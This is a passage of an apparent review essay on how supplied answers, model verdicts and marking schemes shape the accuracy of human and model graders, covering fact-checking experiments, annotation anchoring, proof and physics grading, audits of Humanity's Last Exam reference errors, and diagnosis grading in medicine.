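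*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reduces this problem by using two labels. A model judge marks a comment as a hit if it identifies the known bug, and as a valid suggestion if it makes some other useful point. The benchmark reports the share of known bugs found and the share of all comments that were useful. But the judge can't use the reference to decide whether one of these other points is valid.

OpenAI met the same limit with the code reviewer it built after CriticGPT. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical deployment. The researchers tested the new reviewer with different amounts of computing and counted how many previously confirmed bugs it found. This test could not show whether new findings were correct without more human input. The researchers also cared more about avoiding false alarms than about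 finding every bug, so they had people judge the reviewer's comments on recent changes to open-source projects.

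## Fact-checking: raters shown a verdict that may be wrong

The raters in these experiments had no gold answer. They had unchecked help from a model, and that help was often wrong. The researchers withheld the correct answers and used them to score the raters, so they could measure how accurate people were with and without help, and what happened when the help was wrong. Most of the cases so far lack this kind of evidence.

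### Checking one sentence at a time

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a series of these experiments at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view became the gold label. Crowdworkers without this training then judged the same sentences and could look things up online.

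The model that helped the raters was a version of Gemini trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid runs that reached that verdict, so it ranges from 50% to 100%.

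Without help, individual crowdworkers matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Majority votes were right on 80.6% of the sentences and the model on 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people and accepting the model's verdict on the rest was 89.3% accurate.

These figures measure accuracy, not agreement. They combine false acceptances and false rejections, so they can't show whether help made raters too trusting of false sentences or too suspicious of true ones.

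### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

In the next round, Jain and colleagues gave different parts of the model's output to separate groups of about 72 people, while another group worked without help. A group in a "debate" condition saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't.

The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the model's verdict was right. The split also applies to raters who did not see the verdict. Everyone who saw quoted evidence also saw the search results. Figures marked ≈ are estimated from the published averages and regression coefficients and could be off by a few points.

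| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | ≈71% | ≈65% |
| Quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | ≈67–71% | ≈78–84% | ≈53–57% |
| Verdict alone | ≈67–71% | ≈78–84% | ≈53–57% |
| Verdict and confidence | ≈68% | ≈78% | ≈53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | ≈45% |
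| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | ≈69% | 84% | ≈46% |
| Debate | 64.9% | ≈69% | ≈58% |

Quoted evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did better when the model was right, but about 19 points worse when it was wrong. They had all the evidence the other group had, so the reasoning and verdict must have misled them.

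It is less clear whether a verdict alone is harmful. Raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong, but the difference was not quite significant. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real effect.

The search results and the debate made little difference, perhaps because raters ignored them. The debate was twice as long as any other kind of help. Every kind of help slowed raters down, and the search results and quoted evidence slowed them more than most.

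It is also unclear why the evidence was safe to show raters. "Model wrong" means that the final verdict was wrong, but the quotations may still have been sound, with the mistake coming later in the reasoning. In that case, raters had no bad evidence to resist. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the intermediate steps separately.

Neither warnings nor a bonus prevented over-reliance. The instructions told raters that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and the screen described each verdict as possibly incorrect. Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for scoring at least 80%. On sentences the model got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the full output still did significantly worse than unaided raters with the same bonus.

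An earlier experiment with 80 crowdworkers had a similar result. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that people who read a model's explanation checked claims faster than people who used a search engine, with similar overall accuracy. However, people relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong, and giving them both the explanation and search results was no better than giving them search results alone.

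### How often a supplied answer has to be right

A verified reference is wrong much less often than the model was on these 280 sentences. The DeepMind figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. If q is the share of verdicts that are right, the expected accuracy is

evidence only: 79.3q + 64.0(1 − q)

evidence, reasoning and verdict: 86q + 45(1 − q)

Showing raters the verdict and showing them only the evidence give equal accuracy when about 74% of verdicts are right. In the experiment 60.5% were right, so it was better to withhold the verdict. If 95% had been right, showing the verdicts would have given an accuracy of about 84%, compared with about 79% for evidence alone. The finding that raters should see evidence and not verdicts therefore doesn't apply to references that are nearly always correct.

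This calculation assumes that raters would treat a verified answer as they treated the model's. They would probably follow it more often, since the DeepMind raters had been told to be sceptical and rejected about one in seven correct verdicts. If raters followed a verdict 97% of the time, whether or not it was right, and 95% of verdicts were right, they would be about 92% accurate but would catch only 3% of the wrong verdicts. A wrong reference answer would mislead raters as a wrong verdict does, and may mislead them more often when the organisers vouch for it.

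The experiments provide no evidence about correct alternatives, because the model's verdict was on the same sentence the rater was reviewing and the rater could copy it.

Organisers could also give raters a verified answer and its source, such as the links SimpleQA's writers recorded. A rater could then check the source when a response contradicts that answer, though none of these studies tested giving raters both.

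### Why the benefit faded

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to measure what evidence would add to the combined system. Their majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. Together with the model's verdicts on the rest, this gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Each sentence received 6.4 ratings on average, at a rate of 14.8 per hour, which is about 26 minutes of human work per sentence.

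In a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer helped. Unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the uncertain sentences. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on the uncertain sentences, significantly worse than unaided raters.

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice on this task and on similar ones for other teams. Quoted evidence saves a beginner the work of finding a good source, so it helps less once a rater has learned to find one. Raters also lose more accuracy by following the verdict as they improve, because the model is still right on only 60.5% of these sentences. A rater who is 67% accurate would lose about 7 points by adopting all the model's verdicts, while one who is 74% accurate would lose about 14. A verified reference should stay useful for longer,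 since few raters will become more accurate than it is.

Much of the apparent two-point gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may have come from raters' practice. The 89.3% came from the first round, when the task was new, whereas the 91.3% came from the evidence round, which everyone who had taken part before could join. In the last round, the evidence group and the unaided group worked at the same time, and the combined systems scored 90.5% and 90.3% respectively. The researchers also chose the 62% confidence threshold using the same sentences they reported results for, which probably makes all the combined scores slightly too high.

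### Candidate answers and pre-filled steps

Rishub Jain also led two later studies with harder and more varied questions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestion was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People got so few of these questions right without help that wrong suggestions could not lower their accuracy much.

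A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a loss. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about facts, deception, bias, unsafe robot actions and other subjects. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with reasons but without the model's confidence. Others used a tool in which Gemini split the question into steps, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest for the rater. The most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer.

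| Questions | Unaided, then with candidate answers | Unaided, then with pre-filled steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5%, then 61.7% | 62.5%, then 64.5% |
| Model wrong | 36.7%, then 20.6% | 36.2%, then 21.8% |
| Model right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |

"Model" means Sonnet in the candidate-answer column and Gemini in the other. Each answered the same question separately, so its answer could differ from the advice raters saw. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the average alone would not show that people with help corrected about two-fifths fewer of the model's errors.

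Showing the right answer next to a wrong one did not help much. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on questions about which of two replies a user preferred. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they presumably found its explanation for the wrong candidate more convincing.

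The largest drop in accuracy, 26.3 points, came from showing candidate answers on FACTS, a set of factual questions that usually require a web search. Sonnet had written those answers without searching the web, and raters may have stopped searching too, though nobody recorded whether they did. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions from legal and medical sources about when to treat groups differently.

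Pre-filled steps can mislead raters even when the model can answer correctly. One FACTS question required naming a Danish director born 24 years after a certain singer and 60 years after a certain film producer. Gemini answered it correctly by itself, and one of three unaided raters found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, after almost ten minutes. The three raters with pre-filled steps didn't see Gemini's final answer. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and named a different wrong director.

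Raters may also follow an answer they doubt. One question asked whether a trading program's report to its manager was deceptive. All three unaided raters correctly said it wasn't, with 50% to 75% confidence. All three raters who saw candidate answers said it was, with 25% to 50% confidence.

The records don't show that Shi and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the differences may reflect who took part. But over-reliance explains the pattern better than a difference in rater skill, because weaker raters would normally do worse on every kind of question. These groups did worse when the model was wrong and better when it was right.

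On a set of questions about different cultures, the study's scoring software at first exaggerated the benefit of pre-filled steps. It discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of answers from people given the steps. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit on those questions until the researchers corrected the scoring. A trial of reference answers could have the same problem if the reference shows raters which format to use.

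### Correcting a draft instead of starting from nothing

Training reduces the influence of a supplied answer but doesn't remove it. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied five students with months of experience annotating grammar. For each word in a sentence, the students recorded its part of speech, which other word it depends on and how the two are related. Researchers use such annotations as gold standards for parsers, the programs that annotate sentences automatically.

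For each of 360 sentences, one student annotated from scratch and another corrected the result. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser, Turbo or RBG. The correctors did not know whether a person or a program had written the draft, and they had to mark their approval word by word so that they wouldn't skip anything. This produced three gold standards for the same sentences. The table shows how often each parser's output matched each gold standard on both the link between words and its label.

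| Gold standard made by correcting | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well against the human standard, but each scored three to four points higher than the other against the standard made from its own draft. This anchoring also reduced quality. A fifth student compared the versions where they differed, without knowing their sources, and preferred the human-based one in 57% to 64% of cases. Where a corrector had approved something that only one parser had produced, the preference for the human version rose to between 74% and 85%. The preference nearly disappeared where both parsers agreed.

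Annotators also agree more when they start from the same draft. In a 1993 experiment that Berzak and colleagues cite, agreement on parts of speech was 92.8% when people annotated from scratch and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Some of that rise may have been real improvement, since the 1993 researchers also judged the corrected versions to be better. Removing errors can raise agreement even without a shared draft. Berzak and colleagues found that their own annotators agreed on 94.8% of parts of speech from scratch, and on 95.7% after separate reviewers had corrected each version. They did not measure agreement between people who corrected the same draft, so the share due to anchoring is unknown.

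The result matters for how organisers write references. Having an expert edit a model's draft is cheaper than having the expert write an answer, but the reference may keep some of the model's mistakes. If so, later grading will favour the model that wrote the draft.

### Judging before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have raters record their own verdict before seeing the supplied answer, then let them change their minds. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs, one where people had to click to see the answer and one where they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

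The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested what to replace. The table shows how well people identified the right ingredient. Its last column combines the three designs, which did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Judging first, clicking or waiting |
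|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had never seen a suggestion. The study was too small to distinguish the designs' effects, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from judging first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw a recommendation only after deciding for themselves.

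Participants rated the three designs as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, whose rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other participants, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Overall accuracy did not improve, which suggests that people also made less use of correct suggestions. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply the following accuracy when the AI was right:

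shown at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

judging first, clicking or waiting: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

On these figures, the designs raise accuracy by 19 points when the suggestion is wrong and lower it by 5 when the suggestion is right, so they raise overall accuracy only if more than about one suggestion in five is wrong. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate and could be noise. Still, making raters judge first is unlikely to raise accuracy much, and could lower it, when the reference is nearly always correct.

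Recording raters' first verdicts could still help organisers find bad references. If several raters independently reach the same verdict and then all reverse it after seeing the reference, someone should check that reference. The study of planted flaws in machine learning experiments also recorded first choices, but from only one person per case. This method requires raters to judge every item unaided first. Unaided raters in the first DeepMind round judged about 25 sentences an hour, so organisers might do this only for a sample.

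## Mathematics, physics and examinations: grading against a model solution

A solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right result by a flawed argument, or by a valid one that the grader did not expect. How well a reference helps graders judge these cases depends on how much of the solution it contains. Besides final answers and full solutions, graders in this field use marking schemes, which split a solution into steps and assign marks to each.

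Most of the evidence about human graders in this field is about their agreement rather than their accuracy, and the studies that compared grading with and without a reference used models as graders. The evidence about wrong references is about accuracy, because experts later checked the problems.

### One problem and four responses

Consider this problem: find the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every positive whole number n, and prove it. The answer is 6. Since 2³ − 2 = 6, no larger number works. To show that 6 always works, the usual proof factorises:

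n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)

These are three consecutive numbers, so at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. Because 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 6.

An examiner might turn this into a mark scheme with one mark for each of five steps: using n = 2 to rule out larger numbers, factorising, noting the even factor, noting the multiple of 3, and explaining why a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6.

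A second proof never factorises. When n goes up by one, the expression grows by

[(n + 1)³ − (n + 1)] − [n³ − n] = 3n(n + 1)

Either n or n + 1 is even, so the expression always grows by a multiple of 6. It starts at 0 when n = 1, so it is always a multiple of 6. The table compares this proof with three other responses, all of which give the answer 6.

| Response | Valid proof | Rater with the final answer | Rater who applies the scheme literally |
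|---|---|---|---|
| Factorises, as in the scheme | Yes | Accepts | 5 marks |
| Rules out larger numbers, then shows growth by 3n(n + 1) | Yes | Accepts | 1 mark |
| Factorises, but argues that a number divisible by two others is divisible by their product | No | Accepts | 4 marks |
| Gets 6, 24 and 60 from n = 2, 3 and 4, and guesses 6 | No | Accepts | 1 mark |

The third response relies on a false rule, since 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. It still earns four marks, while the second proof, which is complete, earns only one, the same as a guess. Even with the full solution, a rater would have to judge whether the second proof's different method was valid.

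An examiner can add a line giving full marks to any other complete proof. This prevents false rejection only if raters can recognise a complete proof. The examiner can also write another scheme for a second method, but cannot foresee every method.

Even a marking scheme that covers only the methods students are expected to use can take several attempts to write. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes four versions of a scheme for grading student-written solutions from 0 to 5. The second removed ambiguities in the first by giving each mark its own criteria, so that a solution could qualify for only one mark.

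### What examples and meetings add to a marking scheme

School examiners usually have more than a mark scheme to guide them. *Tools for the trade* explains that the regulator required British exam boards to standardise marking, for example by holding meetings and handing out exemplar scripts. These scripts are students' answers that the principal examiner has already marked, so they show how to apply the scheme to real work.

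Baird, Greatorex and Bell (2004), in *What makes marking reliable?*, tested the effects of exemplar scripts and examiner meetings on marking. In their first experiment, all the examiners had a marking scheme, and some also received exemplar scripts and feedback on the marking of those scripts. In the second, all had the scheme and the exemplars, but only some attended a meeting to discuss the scheme. Neither the exemplars nor the meeting made marking more reliable.

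According to *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?*, standardisation meetings did not help experienced examiners of GCSE history, an exam that pupils usually take at 16. This was true whether the examiners agreed on an interpretation of the mark scheme among themselves or the principal examiner tried to impose one.

These results suggest that experienced examiners with a marking scheme gain little from further examples of how to use it. A newly recruited rater might gain more. Every examiner had a scheme, so the results don't show that references are useless. The experiments measured reliability, which is mainly about consistency, and did not vary how unusual the students' answers were. They cannot show whether exemplars make examiners more or less willing to accept a correct alternative.

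If meetings add little, exam boards can save money by training markers online instead. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014) reviews studies of this change, which reported that training became faster and cheaper with no loss of marking accuracy.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how many faulty solutions a rater would accept based on the final answer. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions from three leading models to 79 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects. For each solution, they separately recorded whether the final answer was correct and where the first false step occurred.

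The final answer was correct in 154 solutions, but 24 of those (about 16%) contained an error in the reasoning, which a rater who checked only the final answer would have missed. The 24 include solutions with harmless errors, because any false claim counted, even one made while trying an approach that the model later dropped. The lead author settled the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases, so the figure depends heavily on one person's judgment.

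Finding the first false step was difficult even for people who knew the subject. In a pilot with 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first false step only 43% of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance.

Yeadon and colleagues also had eight models look for errors in solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. They warned the models in the prompt that a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Seeing the answer raised the models' balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. The models caught 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but no more of those that ended in a right one (a change of −8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3).

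The final answer thus helped the models check the conclusion but not the argument. Although people might use it differently, it gives them no more information about the intermediate steps than it gave the models.

### Human judges of model-written proofs

Many proof problems state the result in the question, so a final answer is no use as a reference. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, human judges saw the problem, an anonymous proof and a reference solution if one was available. They labelled the proof correct or incorrect and explained why. Judges can therefore accept any valid proof, and they avoid the worst problem with a step-by-step scheme, which is having to match a proof to marks for another method.

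The judges could decline to grade a proof that was too complicated or outside their expertise, and could mark a verdict as uncertain. Fewer than 3% of the proofs have a verdict marked uncertain, which indicates how confident the judges were but doesn't measure how often they were right. The judges saw a reference whenever one existed, so their verdicts can't show how much the references helped.

After several hundred proofs, the organisers added a summary of each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts. This is some evidence that the judges did not over-rely on the summaries, but they could have accepted a misleading description without their overall agreement with the model changing. The organisers left the summaries out of experiments in which a model judge selected the proofs, to avoid adding to any bias.

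Two studies compared grading with and without a reference, using models as graders and human grades as the standard. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that models struggled to judge how much progress an incomplete proof made when they had neither a solution nor a grading scheme, especially on problems they could not solve themselves. The researchers inspected 20 of the largest disagreements, all of at least four points, and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors.

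Having a scheme seemed to matter more than how it was worded. The grades o3 gave were within one point of the experts' for 70.0% of proofs when it used schemes written by Gemini, and for 70.4% when it used its own. However, its ranking of the proofs matched the experts' somewhat less closely when it used its own schemes.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), hiding the marking scheme made models much worse at ranking proofs in the same order as human graders, but had less effect on the average size of their grading errors. Both studies measure how closely models matched human grades, so a model that marked down an unusual method would have scored well if the human graders had done the same.

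### Experts who had to correct their own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found errors in experts' reference solutions while testing AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. The experts had supplied both the problems and the solutions, mostly by adapting calculations from their own recent papers. The researchers asked for numerical answers so that graders would not have to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

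GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made errors on several problems. The researchers looked again and consulted the specialists, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every case the specialists corrected, so its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of corrections, but each was worth two percentage points. If there were four, Astra would have scored 90% against the original references instead of 98%.

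The one remaining failure is also debatable. No agent solved the problem, which asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, but Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution plays on the terms in the question.

Two other problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the researchers widened the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had chosen. This was fair to the agents they tested, but another agent might choose a valid convention that the key does not include.

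The writers who made these mistakes were careful and qualified. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day to solve, and one of the researchers spent about a day adapting a calculation from a paper he had co-written. Checking a reference answer by redoing a calculation of that length may take about as long as writing it did.

### How many answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used AI analysis and human experts to examine HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the finding that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the benchmark's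 reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports later audits by the benchmark's makers, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single expert's objection is enough to count, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts had to object rather than from different views of the same answers.

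In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models then attempted each question up to eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision, approving 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final group chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

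It would be wrong to conclude that 1,832 questions had bad answers. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders don't normally use, and uncertain questions may be fine. A better estimate comes from the models' scores. On the text-only questions, the corrections raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.95 points overall and by 38.04 points among questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up

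9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 26%

of the total. Gemini 3 Pro's scores give the same share. This figure still covers faulty questions as well as faulty answers.

In one corrected question, a small language model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The task is to state how often the checker would accept the draft if both were the same model. The reference answer was "less than always", because hardware can introduce small numerical differences. The experts changed it to "always", because the question was about the method, not the hardware.

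Physics has the widest range of estimates. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One of these required a standard number of load cycles for a fatigue test, and the reference assumed 10 million, although 1 million is equally common.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many more flaws. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only physics questions from HLE, and physics PhD students then examined the 98 questions on which every attempt was marked wrong. The students blamed the question or its reference answer in 86 cases, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in 8.

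Some of these references were plainly wrong. One question asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The reference answer was −√2, although neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. Its writer had derived the right expression but made an error in the final arithmetic, which should have given 2 − √2.

| Audit of HLE | Questions checked | Result |
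|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicted 29% of answers |
| The benchmark's makers | All subjects | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| The benchmark's makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with about 18%, or 25% with one reviewer |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Question or answer changed in roughly 26% of text-only items |
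| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16% of answers wrong or physically impossible |
| Ansari and colleagues | 202 physics questions, of which they audited 98 | At least 43% had a faulty question or answer |

The 43% includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions, which partly explains why it is so much higher than 16%. The students also saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding, and anchoring on these may have raised the figure. Two students reviewed 84 of the 98 cases and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each disagreement.

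The model's improved score is not independent support for the students' verdicts. After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But if it had scored zero on those questions, removing them would by itself have raised the score to

47.3% × 202 / 116 ≈ 82%

even if the students had been wrong about every one of them.

The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. Half test reasoning and half test knowledge.

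### Why bad references matter more as models improve

A model that gets most problems wrong loses little to bad references, because it would have failed many of those problems anyway. Suppose that a share e of references is wrong, that the model solves a share a of problems whether or not the reference is right, and that its answers never match a wrong reference. A rater who follows the references then rejects every answer to a problem with a bad reference, as well as the model's real mistakes on the others. The share of rejected answers that are in fact correct is

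e·a / [e + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

With 10% of references wrong, this gives:

| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of rejected answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |

The references have the same error rate in every row. The share of rejected answers that are correct rises mainly because the model makes fewer real mistakes, while the wrong references continue to cause rejections. Better references delay the problem but don't remove it. If only 2% of references are wrong, about 28% of rejected answers are correct when the model's true accuracy is 95%, and 66% when it is 99%.

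The real share may be somewhat lower, since writers probably make more mistakes on hard problems, which models are also more likely to get wrong. The pattern still fits the results of expert review, which overturned most of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors on HLE and all but one of Astra's on *TheoPhysEval*. If developers reward a model for matching these references during training, a strong model loses reward mostly for correct answers, and Ansari and colleagues warn that this could reinforce wrong behaviour.

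### Challenging a reference

The simplest remedy for a faulty reference is to let raters report it. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* could mark a problem or its reference solution as malformed, and the organisers used these marks to filter the data. HLE had a bug bounty, which paid people for finding errors. Both methods depend on someone noticing that the reference is wrong.

Strong models can help decide which references to check. Astra's solutions to the physics problems cost less than $3 each on average, far less than a day of an expert's time. Zhai and colleagues also found that models were often confident in answers that were marked wrong because of a faulty reference. After the corrections, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy shrank sharply on the affected questions. A confident answer that contradicts the reference is therefore a good reason to have an expert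 check the reference, but not to change it without one.

The expert should ideally attempt the problem before seeing either answer. In a review of two other physics benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues had reviewers outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, then repair the question or the reference where they could. The reviewers found flaws in 30 of 50 questions on CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 on CritPt. However, each question had only one reviewer, and reviewers could use AI tools, so some of the new references may contain a model's mistakes.

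CritPt's makers keep its reference answers private to prevent models from learning them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% under the official grading of all 70 questions. When Ansari and colleagues' reviewers wrote their own references for 56 of them, it scored 82.6% before anyone had repaired a question. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in grading, but without the official references they could not establish which verdicts were wrong or why.

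Checking only rejected answers also biases the result. If a model makes the same mistake as the reference, the rater accepts the answer and nobody looks at it again. The audit of HLE's physics questions could therefore find only reference errors that had lowered the model's score. To find errors that had raised it, organisers would also have to send experts a sample of the accepted answers. They would then need to regrade every model's responses whenever they corrected a reference.

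## Medicine and professional work: the cost of expert answers

A reply to a worried patient or a budget for a concert tour can be good in many ways, and a professional may need hours to write even one good version. Cost therefore matters more for such tasks than for questions with one-word answers.

None of the studies below had people grade the same responses with and without a reference. They report the scores graders gave models' work and how often graders agreed, but not how often graders were right. In some studies, a model did the grading.

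### Grading with the diagnosis in view

Diagnosis is the part of medicine that most resembles a mathematics problem with a final answer. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a Google system that talks with patients about their symptoms. Actors played 149 patients, each of whom had one text consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician. AMIE and the physician then each listed three to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first.

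Specialists graded both without knowing which was which. They had the true diagnosis, other acceptable diagnoses, and notes on the ideal tests and treatment. A listed diagnosis counted as a match if the specialist judged it the same as, very close to, or closely related to a reference diagnosis.

A diagnosis works as a reference answer because it is short, it doesn't depend on how the doctor reached it, and a specialist will recognise its synonyms. The acceptable diagnoses cover cases where the symptoms fit more than one disease. In the first section's formula, m is close to 1.

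Consultations vary much more. Two doctors may ask good questions in a different order, explain the same risk differently, or choose different treatments that both work. Tu and colleagues therefore had specialists rate the consultations on scales, many of them taken from medical examinations, using the notes only as a guide.

A grading scale can penalise correct alternatives if it compares a plan with a single reference answer, as it would a diagnosis. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade an OpenAI model, o1-preview, on published hospital cases. When the model proposed further tests, its plan scored 2 points if it was nearly identical to the real one, and 1 if it would have helped or would have reached the diagnosis through a different test. Even a fair grader therefore had to give an equally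 good alternative half marks. The rule can't have changed the results much, because 87.5% of the plans scored 2 points and only 11% scored 1.

Graders can disagree about what counts as "very close" even when the diagnosis is fixed. In the same study, two physicians agreed on 84% of the diagnosis lists, which is a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.39 on one model's lists and 0.69 on another's.

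Some graders have written the reference themselves. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) gave specialists a full case report, including the final diagnosis, and asked them to list five to ten diagnoses worth considering. The specialists then graded five other lists for the same case. They rated how close each list came to the confirmed diagnosis and how complete it was, with instructions to use their own list as the "benchmark/gold standard" for completeness. Each specialist wrote one reference for five gradings, which saves work but risks reference bias, since a specialist may overlook a reasonable diagnosis and then give no credit for it. OpenAI's contractors similarly tended to overrate the code critiques they had written.

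Real patients don't come with a known diagnosis. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 98 patients chat with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases.

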